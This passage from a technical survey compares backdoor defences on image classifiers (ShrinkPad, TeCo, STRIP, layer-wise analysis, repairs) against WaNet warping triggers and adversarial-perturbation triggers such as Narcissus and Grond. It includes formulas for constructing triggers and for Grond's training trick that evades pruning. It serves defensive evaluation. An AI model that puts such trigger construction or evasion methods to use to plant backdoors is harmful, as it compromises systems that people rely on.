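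ShrinkPad in this form returns the network's label for the altered image and rejects no inputs, so the right measures are ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. With ResNet-34, shrinking by four pixels cut the patch's ASR from 100% to 1.5% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 91.4%. Shrinking by two pixels left an ASR of 14.9%. Mirroring the image cut the ASR to 0.8% with less loss of accuracy. However, it had no effect on a symmetrical trigger, and on GTSRB it would turn some signs into others.

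ShrinkPad does not stop a trigger that the network has learned in many positions and sizes. When Li and colleagues randomly mirrored and shrank the poisoned images during training, the patch's ASR stayed at 100% under ShrinkPad. Ordinary augmentation may have a similar effect. Their standard attack stamped the patch after random cropping, so it was always in the same place. A data-poisoning attacker has to stamp the patch before cropping, and the usual crops then move it by up to four pixels during training. ShrinkPad with a four-pixel shrink moves the patch by a similar distance, so the defence may work much less well on a network trained this way.

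### Comparing many corruptions

TeCo looks for images whose predicted label changes under some kinds of corruption but not others. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) apply 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to each image at strengths from 1 to 5. For each corruption, TeCo records the lowest strength that changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The image's score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

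With only five corruptions, a clean image of a plane might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, for a standard deviation of 0.63. A stamped one might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 2, for a standard deviation of 2.23. A threshold of 1 would separate them. But if the trigger still worked under every corruption at every strength, all five numbers would be 6, the standard deviation would be zero, and TeCo would classify the stamped image as clean.

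The table shows the AUROC on PreAct-ResNet18 networks at a 10% poisoning rate. FreqDetector searches the image for unusual frequency patterns without running the suspect network.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: patch | Blended | Input-aware | GTSRB: patch | Blended | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.283 | 0.871 | 0.883 | 0.310 |
| FreqDetector | 0.989 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.925 |
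| TeCo | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.917 | 0.956 |

STRIP's AUROCs for input-aware triggers were well below 0.5, so it usually rated triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. FreqDetector beat TeCo in five of the six columns but was less consistent across triggers. For ISSBA on GTSRB, FreqDetector's AUROC was 0.544 and TeCo's was 0.943. TeCo's lowest AUROC on these two datasets was 0.682, for a plain patch on CIFAR-10 with a different network, MobileViT.

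### Layer-wise feature analysis

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) examines the network's inner layers instead of altering the image. If a backdoor makes the network classify planes stamped with a trigger as birds, a stamped plane starts to resemble birds in a later layer than a real bird does. The method looks for the layers where the two differ most.

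For each class, the defender averages the activations of clean images at every layer in the second half of the network. The cosine similarity between an image's activations and this average measures how typical the image is of its class. The method finds the layer where the similarity of clean images rises most and adds up the similarities at that layer and the two before it. It flags an image labelled "bird" if this total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for clean birds. The method would miss a trigger that produced bird-like activations in these layers.

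The study compares seven defences on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 for GTSRB. The six attacks include a 2-by-2 patch, Blended noise at α = 0.1, ISSBA and input-aware triggers. The defender has 10% of the test images as a clean reserve set. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li turned ShrinkPad, Fine-Pruning and randomised smoothing (which averages predictions over noisy copies) into detectors by flagging images whose predicted label changes. The table lists each defence's true positive rate, then its false positive rate, both averaged over five runs.

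| Defence | CIFAR-10: patch | Blended | Input-aware | GTSRB: patch | Blended | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 10% / 8% | 7% / 6% | 13% / 6% | 13% / 22% | 10% / 20% | 18% / 18% |
| ShrinkPad | 94% / 13% | 50% / 13% | 43% / 8% | 95% / 12% | 12% / 11% | 31% / 16% |
| Fine-Pruning | 96% / 17% | 96% / 16% | 97% / 23% | 89% / 19% | 31% / 4% | 94% / 6% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% / 31% | 100% / 31% | 83% / 31% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 6% | 44% / 11% |
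| STRIP | 69% / 12% | 65% / 12% | 2% / 14% | 32% / 9% | 80% / 11% | 7% / 11% |
| SCAn | 97% / 1% | 100% / 0% | 84% / 0% | 46% / 3% | 46% / 4% | 0% / 19% |
| Layer-wise analysis | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 7% | 100% / 5% |

The layer-wise method also caught 99% of ISSBA images on CIFAR-10 and 100% on GTSRB, while STRIP caught 56% and 13%. STRIP's threshold was the 10th percentile of clean entropies, so it wrongly flags about 10% of clean images. Flagging 10% of images at random would catch 10% of triggered images, and STRIP did worse than that on input-aware triggers.

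STRIP's results for patches are much worse here than in its original study. Mixing two images equally halves the trigger's contrast, which could hide a 2-by-2 patch. Xue and colleagues also tested STRIP on faint patches, and it caught 96% on CIFAR-10 but only 74% on GTSRB, with false alarm rates of about 10% and 11%. But faintness can't be the whole explanation, because in Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP missed only 0.1% of images with a 90% transparent trigger. Running each group's code on the same poisoned networks would show whether the trigger or the implementation matters more.

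On GTSRB, detection depended heavily on the choice of layer. Activation Clustering caught 0.3% of patch images using the layer before the classifier, but 96% using the layers chosen by the new method. The same change raised SCAn's detection rate from 46% to 86%. The new method itself caught only 1.3% when it used the layer before the classifier.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li's method still caught over 99% of patch images on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, the lowest they tried. Lower rates may be much harder, since the functional attribution study got weak results at 0.1%.

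### Conditions a test must state

Testers must state how the defender chose the threshold, which should depend on clean images alone. STRIP can use a percentile of clean entropies, but Jebreel and colleagues chose 2.5 standard deviations for its balance of true and false positives. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, this threshold would flag 0.6% of clean images, but the actual rate on GTSRB was about 6%. Testers should therefore measure false alarms on clean images not used to set the threshold. Liu and colleagues tried a threshold of 1 for TeCo against every attack. With this threshold and convolutional networks, TeCo classified 85% of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 92% on GTSRB.

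The test also has to report the extra queries and the delay per image. SCALE-UP needs five extra queries and TeCo up to 75. Gao and colleagues found that ten overlays were enough for STRIP on GTSRB, and these added 6.1 milliseconds to a normal prediction time of 4.6 milliseconds. At 4.6 milliseconds each, 75 queries run one after another would take about a third of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost five metres. Batching the copies shortens the delay, and SCALE-UP was then only about 5% slower than normal prediction, but batching doesn't reduce the number of queries a customer may have to pay for.

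Activation Clustering and SCAn compare groups of inputs, so a report of the test should state how many images each method needs and what share of them carry the trigger. Results from a large batch of triggered images may not apply to a single triggered image among thousands of clean ones.

The test should specify what happens to rejected images. If a car ignores a rejected stop sign, the attacker has still caused it to miss the sign. The system could ask a person, use another network or wait for the next camera frame, and the tester should measure accuracy with that fallback. Waiting may not help if neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so on GTSRB the tester should also count how many physical signs the detector rejects in every frame. The remaining ASR is the share of triggered images that pass the detector and receive the target label.

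### A 10% false alarm rate when attacks are rare

If a service receives 100,000 images a day and ten carry a trigger, a detector with a 10% false alarm rate rejects 9,999 clean images. Even if it catches all ten triggered images, only about one in 1,000 rejected images carries a trigger. At five seconds per image, a person would need about 14 hours to check a day's rejections. With STRIP's 69% detection rate for patches on CIFAR-10, the detector would miss about three of the ten triggered images.

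At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector rejects about 1,000 clean images, and checking them takes less than an hour and a half.

False alarms also reduce the number of useful answers. If a network is 94% accurate and the detector rejects 10% of clean images at random, only about 85% of clean images receive a correct label unless a fallback handles the rejected ones. That is a loss of more than nine points, compared with less than four for the good repair in the earlier example.

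## Testing against image-warping triggers

To apply an image-warping trigger, the attacker bends the whole image very slightly, so that each pixel takes its colour from a point a fraction of a pixel away. The attacker adds no patch that a defence could find and mixes in no second picture, and a plane still looks like a plane. The standard attack of this kind is WaNet, short for "warping-based poisoned networks", which Nguyen and Tran (2021) presented a year after their input-aware attack.

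### How WaNet bends an image

The attacker draws one warping field, M, and applies it to every poisoned image. The field starts as a coarse grid of k by k control points spread evenly over the picture, with k = 4 in the main experiments. Each of the 16 points gets two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for its horizontal shift and one for its vertical shift. The attacker divides all 32 numbers by their mean absolute value and multiplies them by a strength s:

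$$P = s\,\frac{R}{\operatorname{mean}|R|}, \qquad R = \operatorname{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2)$$

The full field is then

$$M = \phi(\uparrow P)$$

The arrow stands for bicubic interpolation, which turns the 16 shifts into a smooth field with one shift per pixel. The function φ clips the field so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the image.

The attacker builds the warped image by giving each pixel the brightness found at its shifted position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the value is a weighted average of the nearest ones. For example, if the field shifts the sampling position a quarter of a pixel to the right, and the original pixel has brightness 200 and its right-hand neighbour 100, the new value is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 100 = 175. In a patch of plain sky, neighbouring pixels are equally bright and warping changes nothing, so most of the visible difference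 lies along edges.

### How far the pixels move

Nguyen and Tran use s = 0.5. They describe adding M to a grid of pixel positions before rescaling the result to run from −1 to 1, the range that PyTorch's sampling function expects. By that description, M is in pixels, so a control point moves half a pixel along each axis on average, and about one pixel at most.

A published script gives half as much. RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), the code for the detector by Wang, Mei and colleagues, includes a WaNet training script that computes the sampling positions as

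$$\text{grid} = \text{identity} + \frac{s\,N}{32}$$

where N is the smooth field before multiplication by s, and the identity grid already runs from −1 to 1. The 32 pixels in a row have 31 gaps between them, so one unit on this scale is 15.5 pixels. The average shift at a control point is therefore 0.5/32 × 15.5, or about 0.24 pixels along each axis, and the largest is about 0.48. Pixels between two control points that pull in opposite directions move less.

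This is another group's version, so Nguyen and Tran may have run something different. Still, two testers could both report s = 0.5 and use warps that differ in size by a factor of two. A study should use the saved field to calculate the average displacement and report it in pixels.

A shift of the same number of pixels distorts a large image proportionally less than a small one. In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Using the WaNet Method*, Styslavski (2024) needed stronger warps to attack a network that estimates the angle of a person's head from 224-by-224 images. The backdoor worked on 0.16% of warped images at s = 0.25, 63% at s = 0.75 and 99.84% at s = 1.25. As with patches, the tester should resize GTSRB images before warping them.

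Nguyen and Tran judged the warp almost invisible when k was below 6 and s below 0.75. Very low values weaken the attack, because the warped images are so similar to clean ones that the network treats their labels as ordinary labelling errors.

### Why WaNet needs a noise mode

WaNet assigns each training image (x, y) at random to one of three modes. With W for the warping operation and t for the target label, the image becomes

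$$(x,y) \mapsto \begin{cases} (W(x, M),\ t) & \text{attack mode, 10\%} \\ (W(x,\ M + \text{jitter}),\ y) & \text{noise mode, 20\%} \\ (x,\ y) & \text{clean mode, 70\%} \end{cases}$$

The jitter shifts each pixel separately and at random. In RUSSS's script, these shifts average 0.24 pixels along each axis, the same as the main warp at its control points. A noise image of a plane therefore contains the attacker's warp plus random shifts of similar size, and it keeps the label "airplane".

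Nguyen and Tran also trained networks without noise mode. Clean accuracy and ASR were similar to those with noise mode, but Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger for each class, detected the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the trigger it recovered for the target class was a few scattered points. For a clean network, the recovered trigger was large and shaped like an airplane. They concluded that the networks trained without noise mode had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp.

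The artefacts probably come from averaging neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine detail. This blur may be easier for a network to detect than a warp of a quarter of a pixel. Noise images are blurred in a similar way but keep their correct labels, so blur alone no longer predicts the target class.

Styslavski applied other random warps to his test images. They set off the backdoor in 44% of cases when he had trained without noise mode, and in 0.12% when he had trained with it. He used one network of each kind and a different task, but the check is easy to run on CIFAR-10. The tester draws several new 4-by-4 grids, warps the test images with them and counts how many receive the target label. This is a useful addition to Nguyen and Tran's test with the jittered warp, which the network had already seen in training.

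### Using WaNet as data poisoning

Nguyen and Tran designed noise mode for an attacker who trains the network, and the toolkits also apply it during training. BackdoorBench's *attack.Wanet* documentation describes training "with backdoor modification simultaneously", with the attack and noise shares set for each batch. RUSSS's script also warps images batch by batch. If the batches are shuffled, an average image is in attack mode for about ten of every 100 epochs and clean for about 70, so the network trains on the same plane both clean and in attack mode.

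A data-poisoning attacker has to warp the images once and store them. If the attacker stores only the attack images, this at least approximately reproduces Nguyen and Tran's ablation of WaNet without noise mode. The backdoor should still work, but other warps are likely to trigger it too, and Neural Cleanse is likely to detect it. Catching this version therefore does not show that a detector works against the full WaNet attack, which includes noise mode.

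The attacker could store the noise images too. That would mean altering 30% of the dataset, or 15,000 images on CIFAR-10, of which 5,000 have false labels. A reported poisoning rate of 10% would count only the relabelled images. The jitter on each stored image would also stay the same throughout training, so the network could memorise the noise images instead of learning to ignore jitter in general.

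A tester can measure how much this matters by training three networks with the same warping field: one with fresh warps in each batch, one on stored attack and noise images, and one on stored attack images alone. The tester can then compare the networks' ASR, response to new warps and Neural Cleanse index. The stored images need a lossless file format, because JPEG compression could change the fine detail that carries the trigger.

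A tester can also get the settings wrong without any warning. In RUSSS's script, cross_ratio is the number of noise images per attack image, so a value of 2 gives the intended 20%. BackdoorBench's documentation describes a parameter of the same name as the share of noise images in a batch. A tester who followed that description and entered 0.2 in RUSSS's script would get only 2% noise images. Printing the number of images in each mode takes one line of code and would expose the mistake.

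### The original tests

The table shows the attack's performance on PreAct-ResNet18. Noise accuracy is the share of test images the model classifies correctly after the jittered warp.

| | Clean accuracy | ASR | Noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 94.43% | 93.36% | 91.47% |
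| GTSRB, all-to-all | 99.39% | 98.31% | 98.96% |

The attack worked consistently across different random warping fields. Eight networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with a different field, had an average ASR of 99.40%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Nguyen and Tran also used a phone to photograph 50 clean and 50 warped images displayed on a screen, and the network still gave the target label to 96% of the warped ones.

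RUSSS's script counts every test image in the ASR, even those already in the target class, so a tester who reuses the script has to remove those images first.

Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 GTSRB images with warped copies of them and asked 40 people which were genuine, after explaining how the attack worked. They repeated this for four other attacks. Participants misjudged 28% of all images in the WaNet test, and no more than 7.7% with any other attack. They took 38.6% of the warped images for genuine and wrongly rejected 17.4% of the clean ones. The warp is therefore much harder to see than a patch or a blended picture, but people who have been told how the attack works still do far better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. The warp may also be easier to spot on traffic signs than on frogs and dogs, which have no regular shapes to judge it against. The two warped images that participants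 spotted most often had a circle that was not quite round and an edge that was slightly curved.

The same study ran four defences, and WaNet got past all of them:

- The Neural Cleanse index stayed below the threshold of 2 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was lower than for a clean network.
- Nguyen and Tran deleted neurons in the order that Fine-Pruning prescribes, and at no point was clean accuracy much higher than the ASR.
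- STRIP, which overlays other images on the input, found similar entropy for warped and clean images. Nguyen and Tran explain that the overlay breaks the warp.
- Spectral Signatures gave warped and clean images overlapping scores on CIFAR-10.

These results made WaNet a common test for later defences. They are also from 2021, and later work overturns at least one of them.

### Repairs mostly remove the warp

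Iwahana and colleagues also tested their nine repairs against WaNet, with the same settings as for the patch and Blended attacks. The target is the first class in each dataset. The table lists clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.41% / 99.59% | 93.99% / 97.07% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.35% / 0.79% | 95.76% / 10.79% |
| CLP | 10.23% / 100.00% | 20.59% / 100.00% |
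| ANP | 92.73% / 1.48% | 84.39% / 0.00% |
| RNP | 93.40% / 87.78% | 87.75% / 0.00% |
| TSBD | 88.14% / 83.56% | 91.82% / 94.20% |
| FT-SAM | 92.57% / 1.28% | 95.36% / 0.01% |
| SAU | 91.48% / 1.57% | 95.04% / 0.03% |
| FST | 93.33% / 2.23% | 89.81% / 0.01% |
| Latent-change repair | 92.39% / 0.52% | 95.60% / 0.00% |

FT-SAM, SAU and the new latent-change repair all brought the ASR below 2% on both datasets and lost at most two points of accuracy. On GTSRB, the warp backdoor was much easier to remove than a patch backdoor. In the same study, FT-SAM reduced the warp attack's ASR to 0.01% but left the patch attack's at 100%. A backdoor that responds to such a faint change may depend on finely balanced weights, which a little further training disrupts.

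Fine-Pruning's result on CIFAR-10 is the opposite of the one from 2021, probably because of fine-tuning. Nguyen and Tran plotted accuracy while they deleted neurons, whereas the full method trains the pruned network further on clean images. The rise in clean accuracy on GTSRB, from 93.99% to 95.76%, suggests that Iwahana and colleagues included this step. Styslavski's result also supports this explanation. He trained his network for another 128 epochs on clean images without pruning, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.9% to 0.4%. He used the full clean training set, though, and a defender with 5% of it might do worse. The table above doesn't include plain fine-tuning, which may explain most of the successful repairs.

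CLP destroyed the classifier on CIFAR-10, so its ASR of 100% doesn't mean that the backdoor survived. The accuracy of 10.23% is about what a network gets if it labels every image "airplane", and such a network labels warped images "airplane" too.

ANP and RNP need a closer check on GTSRB, where they reduced the ASR to zero but lowered accuracy by about ten and six points respectively. The target there is the rare 20 km/h sign, and a network that never outputs this label has an ASR of zero even if it still responds to the warp. Accuracy on genuine 20 km/h signs would show whether the repaired networks still output the label. Robust accuracy is especially informative for warps because a warp doesn't cover any part of the object, so a well-repaired network should classify warped images almost as accurately as clean ones.

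### Input detectors disagree between datasets

Jebreel and colleagues included WaNet in their comparison of seven input detectors. Their own method, layer-wise feature analysis, detected 91% of warped images on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 1.5%, and all of them on GTSRB with a false positive rate of 6.5%. The 91% was its lowest detection rate in the twelve tests, so the warp was the hardest of the six triggers for it to detect on CIFAR-10.

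STRIP did as badly on CIFAR-10 as predicted in the original paper, flagging 8% of warped images and 12% of clean ones. On GTSRB it flagged 34% of warped images, about three times its false positive rate. This detection rate is too low to be useful, but it suggests that some warps still trigger the backdoor when another image is overlaid.

Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the image, caught 98% of warped images on CIFAR-10 but no more than 13% of images with any other trigger. On GTSRB it caught 10% of warped images and wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones. The CIFAR-10 network may have relied on fine pixel differences, which random noise wipes out, although noise mode should prevent this and the trigger survived much rougher treatment in the phone-camera test. The two studies used different networks and code, so this CIFAR-10 network may still have learned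 the artefacts. Testing it on images with new random warps would show whether it had.

ShrinkPad, which shrinks and moves the image, caught 36% of warped images on CIFAR-10 and 66% on GTSRB, with false positive rates of 18% and 15%. Moving the image by a few pixels also moves the warp, but the warp varies so smoothly that neighbouring parts of it are similar. The network may therefore still respond to the shifted warp, particularly if it was trained with random crops.

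### Are warped images inseparable from clean ones?

Nguyen and Tran claim that a filter on latent representations can't find warped training images. They took 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 1,172 warped with WaNet, computed their representations, and projected them onto the direction of greatest variance, as Spectral Signatures does. The histograms of the two sets were, in their words, "completely inseparable". They suggest that WaNet's backdoor, unlike older ones, doesn't depend on a few dominant neurons.

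*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), however, reports that poisoned and clean images of the target class form two separate clusters on CIFAR-10 across a diverse set of poisoning attacks, although it also presents attacks that avoid this separation. Jebreel and colleagues tested two filters that rely on this separation against WaNet, applying them to incoming images instead of training data. On CIFAR-10, SCAn caught 98.6% of warped images and wrongly flagged 1.1% of clean ones. Activation Clustering caught 99.2% but also flagged 32% of clean images.

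WaNet's backdoor looks even more conspicuous in the results from Iwahana and colleagues. They measure how short a shift in latent space can move all clean images into a given class. WaNet's target class scored −2.91 on CIFAR-10 and −3.88 on GTSRB, further from the average than the target class of a patch attack (−2.35 and −2.77) or Blended (−2.60 and −2.99). On CIFAR-10, WaNet's target class alone accounts for about 85% of the variance in shift length among the ten classes, compared with 55% for the patch. The method flags the WaNet networks on both datasets.

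These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Nguyen and Tran checked for separation along only one direction. Suppose clean airplanes have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A, perhaps because their backgrounds vary, and of 1 along direction B. Suppose also that warped images differ from clean ones only by a shift of 5 along B. If warped images make up 19% of the sample, the shift adds 0.19 × 0.81 × 25, or about 3.8, to the variance along B, bringing it to about 4.8, compared with 100 along A. Spectral Signatures uses the direction of greatest variance, which is A, where the two groups overlap completely. SCAn accounts for natural variation and can find the gap of five standard deviations along B. Overlap along A therefore shows that Spectral Signatures fails, but other filters may still work.

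The score used by Iwahana and colleagues measures how easily images from other classes cross into the target class, not whether warped images in that class differ from genuine airplanes. A model detector could succeed with this score even if no filter could pick out the warped images.

On GTSRB, the filters did much worse. SCAn caught 54% of warped images. Activation Clustering caught only 0.4% and flagged 26% of the clean ones, apparently because it split the data into two groups and flagged the wrong one. The layer-wise method caught every warped image on the same network, so the network's activations did differ between warped and clean images, but not in the layer the filters used.

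The claim of inseparability is therefore too strong for CIFAR-10, and on GTSRB whether it holds depends on the layer. A direct test would take one WaNet network with noise mode and train a linear classifier on its latent representations of target-class images, using labels that mark which images are warped. A defender would not have these labels, but the result would give an approximate upper limit on how well a filter using the same layer could work. If the classifier fails on new images, such a filter has little chance. If the classifier succeeds and Spectral Signatures fails, the problem is in the filter.

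Among model detectors, Neural Cleanse represents a trigger as a mask and a fixed pattern, which can't bend an image, so it finds WaNet only if the network has also learned a pixel-level shortcut. FeatureRE trains a network to alter each image, and the latent-change score doesn't rely on pixels, so both suit warps better in principle. However, the latent-change result comes from only one WaNet network per dataset at the standard setting.

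### Results by defence

The table shows the results on warped triggers. It lists the true positive rate and then the false positive rate for filters and input detectors, and the remaining ASR for repairs.

| Defence | Assumption | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Poison dominates the direction of greatest variance | Scores overlap | Not tested | Nguyen and Tran; 1,172 warped and 5,000 clean images |
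| Activation Clustering | Poisoned images form their own cluster | 99% / 32% | 0.4% / 26% | Jebreel and colleagues; incoming images, not training data |
| SCAn | Two averages fit the target class better than one | 99% / 1% | 54% / 2% | As above |
| Neural Cleanse | One small pattern triggers the backdoor | Missed | Missed | Nguyen and Tran; noise mode on. Caught when it was off |
| Latent-change score | The target class needs an unusually short shift | Caught | Caught | Iwahana and colleagues; one network per dataset |
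| Fine-Pruning | Inactive neurons carry the backdoor | 0.8% | 10.8% | Iwahana and colleagues; 5% clean data. Pruning failed in 2021 |
| FT-SAM | Changes to large weights weaken the backdoor | 1.3% | 0.01% | Iwahana and colleagues; no plain fine-tuning for comparison |
| SAU | Adversarial examples can stand in for triggered images | 1.6% | 0.03% | As above |
| Latent-change repair | The short shift imitates the trigger's effect | 0.5% | 0.00% | As above; different settings for each dataset |
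| STRIP | The trigger survives an overlaid image | 8% / 12% | 34% / 11% | Jebreel and colleagues; 10% of test images as clean reserve |
| ShrinkPad | Moving the trigger disables it | 36% / 18% | 66% / 15% | Jebreel and colleagues; flags images whose label changes |
| Randomised smoothing | Noise disables the trigger | 98% / 10% | 10% / 17% | As above |
| Layer-wise analysis | Poisoned images resemble the target class only in late layers | 91% / 1% | 100% / 6% | Jebreel and colleagues; their own method, 10% of test images as clean reserve |

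## Testing against adversarial-perturbation triggers

Adversarial perturbations are faint patterns that make a network misclassify images. Backdoor attackers use them in two ways, which papers often conflate. In label-consistent poisoning, the perturbation only makes the poisoned training images harder to learn, and the trigger is a separate, visible patch. In AdvDoor, Narcissus and Grond, the perturbation itself is the trigger. The difference matters for testing because a perturbation used as a trigger may fool even an unpoisoned network, while a small patch normally won't.

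### Perturbations that only prepare the training images

A clean-label attacker who targets "bird" has to make the network learn a patch even though wings and feathers already explain the label. In label-consistent poisoning, the attacker therefore spoils those features first. The attacker trains a surrogate model as a stand-in for the victim's network and computes a separate perturbation for each bird image:

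$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_s(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f_s is the surrogate, y_i is the true label "bird", and ε limits how far any pixel value may change. The perturbation makes the surrogate's error as large as possible. The attacker then adds the patch and keeps the label. A person still sees a bird, but the patch is now easier for a network to learn than the bird's features. At test time the attacker adds only the patch.

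Some defences against patches therefore also work against adversarial-perturbation triggers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, Li and colleagues found that ShrinkPad, which shrinks and moves the image, cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.7% to 4.8%. Using Neural Cleanse to repair the model cut it to 1.4%. Mirroring the image did not reduce the ASR, which was 98.8%.

Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 18.9% on ResNet-34. On VGG-19 it cut the ASR to 0.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 72.6%. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested the same attack and defence on ResNet-18 and still measured an ASR of 93.57%. Differences in how much each group pruned may explain much of the gap, so a tester should report the share of neurons deleted.

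### Perturbations that are the trigger

AdvDoor's trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that can make a classifier mislabel many different images. According to *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the attacker builds this pattern by adding up perturbations computed for individual images, much as the detector USB does. The attacker then adds the pattern to images from one source class, such as planes, and relabels them as the target class.

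Grond, the attack that Xu and Koffas propose, computes its pattern by gradient descent on the surrogate:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \ell\big(f_s(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

where D is the training set and t is the target label. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pattern on batches of images, so that more of them receive the label t. The attacker then adds it to real target-class images and leaves their labels unchanged.

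Narcissus minimises a similar loss, but only over images that already belong to the target class. The surrogate already classifies most of these correctly, so the search produces a pattern that strengthens its "bird" prediction on images of birds. The pattern doesn't have to change the prediction for a plane to "bird", and at its original strength it may not do so reliably. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) reports that the original attack limits the pattern to 16/255 in training (about 6% of the full brightness range) but amplifies it to 48/255 (about 19%) at test time.

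Published success rates for Narcissus without amplification vary widely. Lederer and colleagues kept the pattern at 16/255 throughout, poisoned 500 images, and measured an ASR of 59% on ResNet-18, averaged over 24 pairs of source and target. Xu and Koffas used the same limit and network type but poisoned 2,500 images and attacked one target class, and they measured 99.64%.

| | Label-consistent | AdvDoor | Narcissus | Grond |
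|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the perturbation | Makes images harder to learn | Trigger | Trigger | Trigger |
| Images used to compute it | Each poisoned image separately | Source class | Target class | All classes |
| Limit on each pixel value | Set by the attacker | Same as Grond in Xu and Koffas's tests | 16/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 16/255 on GTSRB |
| Labels | Unchanged | Changed to the target | Unchanged | Unchanged |
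| Added at test time | Patch only | The same pattern | The pattern, amplified up to 48/255 | The same pattern |
| Control needed | Training data | Training data | Training data | Training procedure |

Xu and Koffas's version of AdvDoor uses Grond's pattern and target class, so their results do not cover the original AdvDoor pattern. Abad and colleagues say the Narcissus trigger differs for each image, but Lederer and colleagues describe a single shared pattern. Testers should publish the pattern they use with their results.

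### Why an aligned pattern may leave less to find

A faint pattern can have a large effect if all its small changes push the network's output in the same direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Suppose that increasing any value by a fixed amount shifts the score for "bird" by the same amount, up for some values and down for others. A pattern that changes every value in the direction that raises the score adds up 3,072 small gains. In random noise of the same strength, most gains and losses cancel out, leaving a typical net effect of √3,072, or about 55, times a single gain. The aligned pattern therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as the noise.

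Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, use a similar argument to explain an attack on ImageNet. If φ(x) is the latent representation just before the final layer, a small pattern δ changes it by approximately

$$\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x) \approx J(x)\,\delta$$

where J(x) measures how sensitive each feature is to each pixel. The score of target t then rises relative to class k by

$$(w_t - w_k)\cdot J(x)\,\delta$$

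where w_t and w_k are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The attacker chooses δ along directions to which the network is already sensitive.

An aligned pattern leaves less for the poisoning to do. Suppose a clean network scores a plane 10 points higher for "airplane" than for "bird". If the pattern closes 7 of those points, training has to supply only a little over 3. Random noise of the same strength would close about 0.1 points, so training would have to build nearly the whole response, probably with larger weights or neurons that react mainly to the trigger. Many repairs and detectors look for these signs. The aligned pattern also acts through features that the network needs to recognise real birds, so deleting the neurons involved would reduce accuracy on clean images.

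Xu and Koffas's results support the first step of this argument. They trained networks with three kinds of trigger, all limited to 8/255. Random noise gave an ASR of 1.28%, perturbations computed separately for each image gave 69.33%, and the universal pattern gave 98.04%.

Resembling the target class does not by itself make a trigger effective, though. Another test used a photograph of a car, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and pasted onto training images without changing their labels. The ASR was 74.64% when the target was "automobile" and 94.42% when it was "airplane". The network could already learn the label "automobile" from the real cars in the training images, so it may have learned less from the small picture pasted onto them.

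### What Grond adds during training

Grond also changes how the network trains. After every epoch, the attacker computes an upper bound on how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, much as the repair method CLP does. If σ_k is the bound for channel k, the attacker resets the channel when

$$\sigma_k > \operatorname{mean}(\sigma) + 3\operatorname{std}(\sigma)$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the channels in that layer. Resetting means replacing the channel's weights with the layer's average, because training did not converge when Xu and Koffas set them to zero. The next epoch partly relearns the backdoor, and the attacker again removes the channels that stand out. Over many epochs, the backdoor should spread over many ordinary-looking channels.

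To check this, they measured each channel's trigger-activated change, averaged over clean images:

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c}\big\|f_k(x) - f_k(x+\delta)\big\|_2$$

where D_c is a small set of clean images and f_k gives the output of channel k. For ten earlier attacks, including AdvDoor and Narcissus, they could always find a threshold at which deleting the channels with the largest change removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. With Grond, deleting those channels also reduced clean accuracy. A pruning method that has to guess which channels matter will probably do worse.

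In an ablation on CIFAR-10 with an InceptionNeXt network, FT-SAM cut the clean-label attack's ASR from 96.81% to 2.37% when the extra training step was left out. With the step, the ASR after FT-SAM was 92.02%. An aligned pattern alone therefore did not protect this backdoor from FT-SAM, and most of Grond's resistance came from the attacker's control of training.

### Adding the trigger to a clean model

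The clean-network control is essential for these attacks because the perturbation causes part of the ASR by itself, and a backdoor defence cannot be expected to remove that part.

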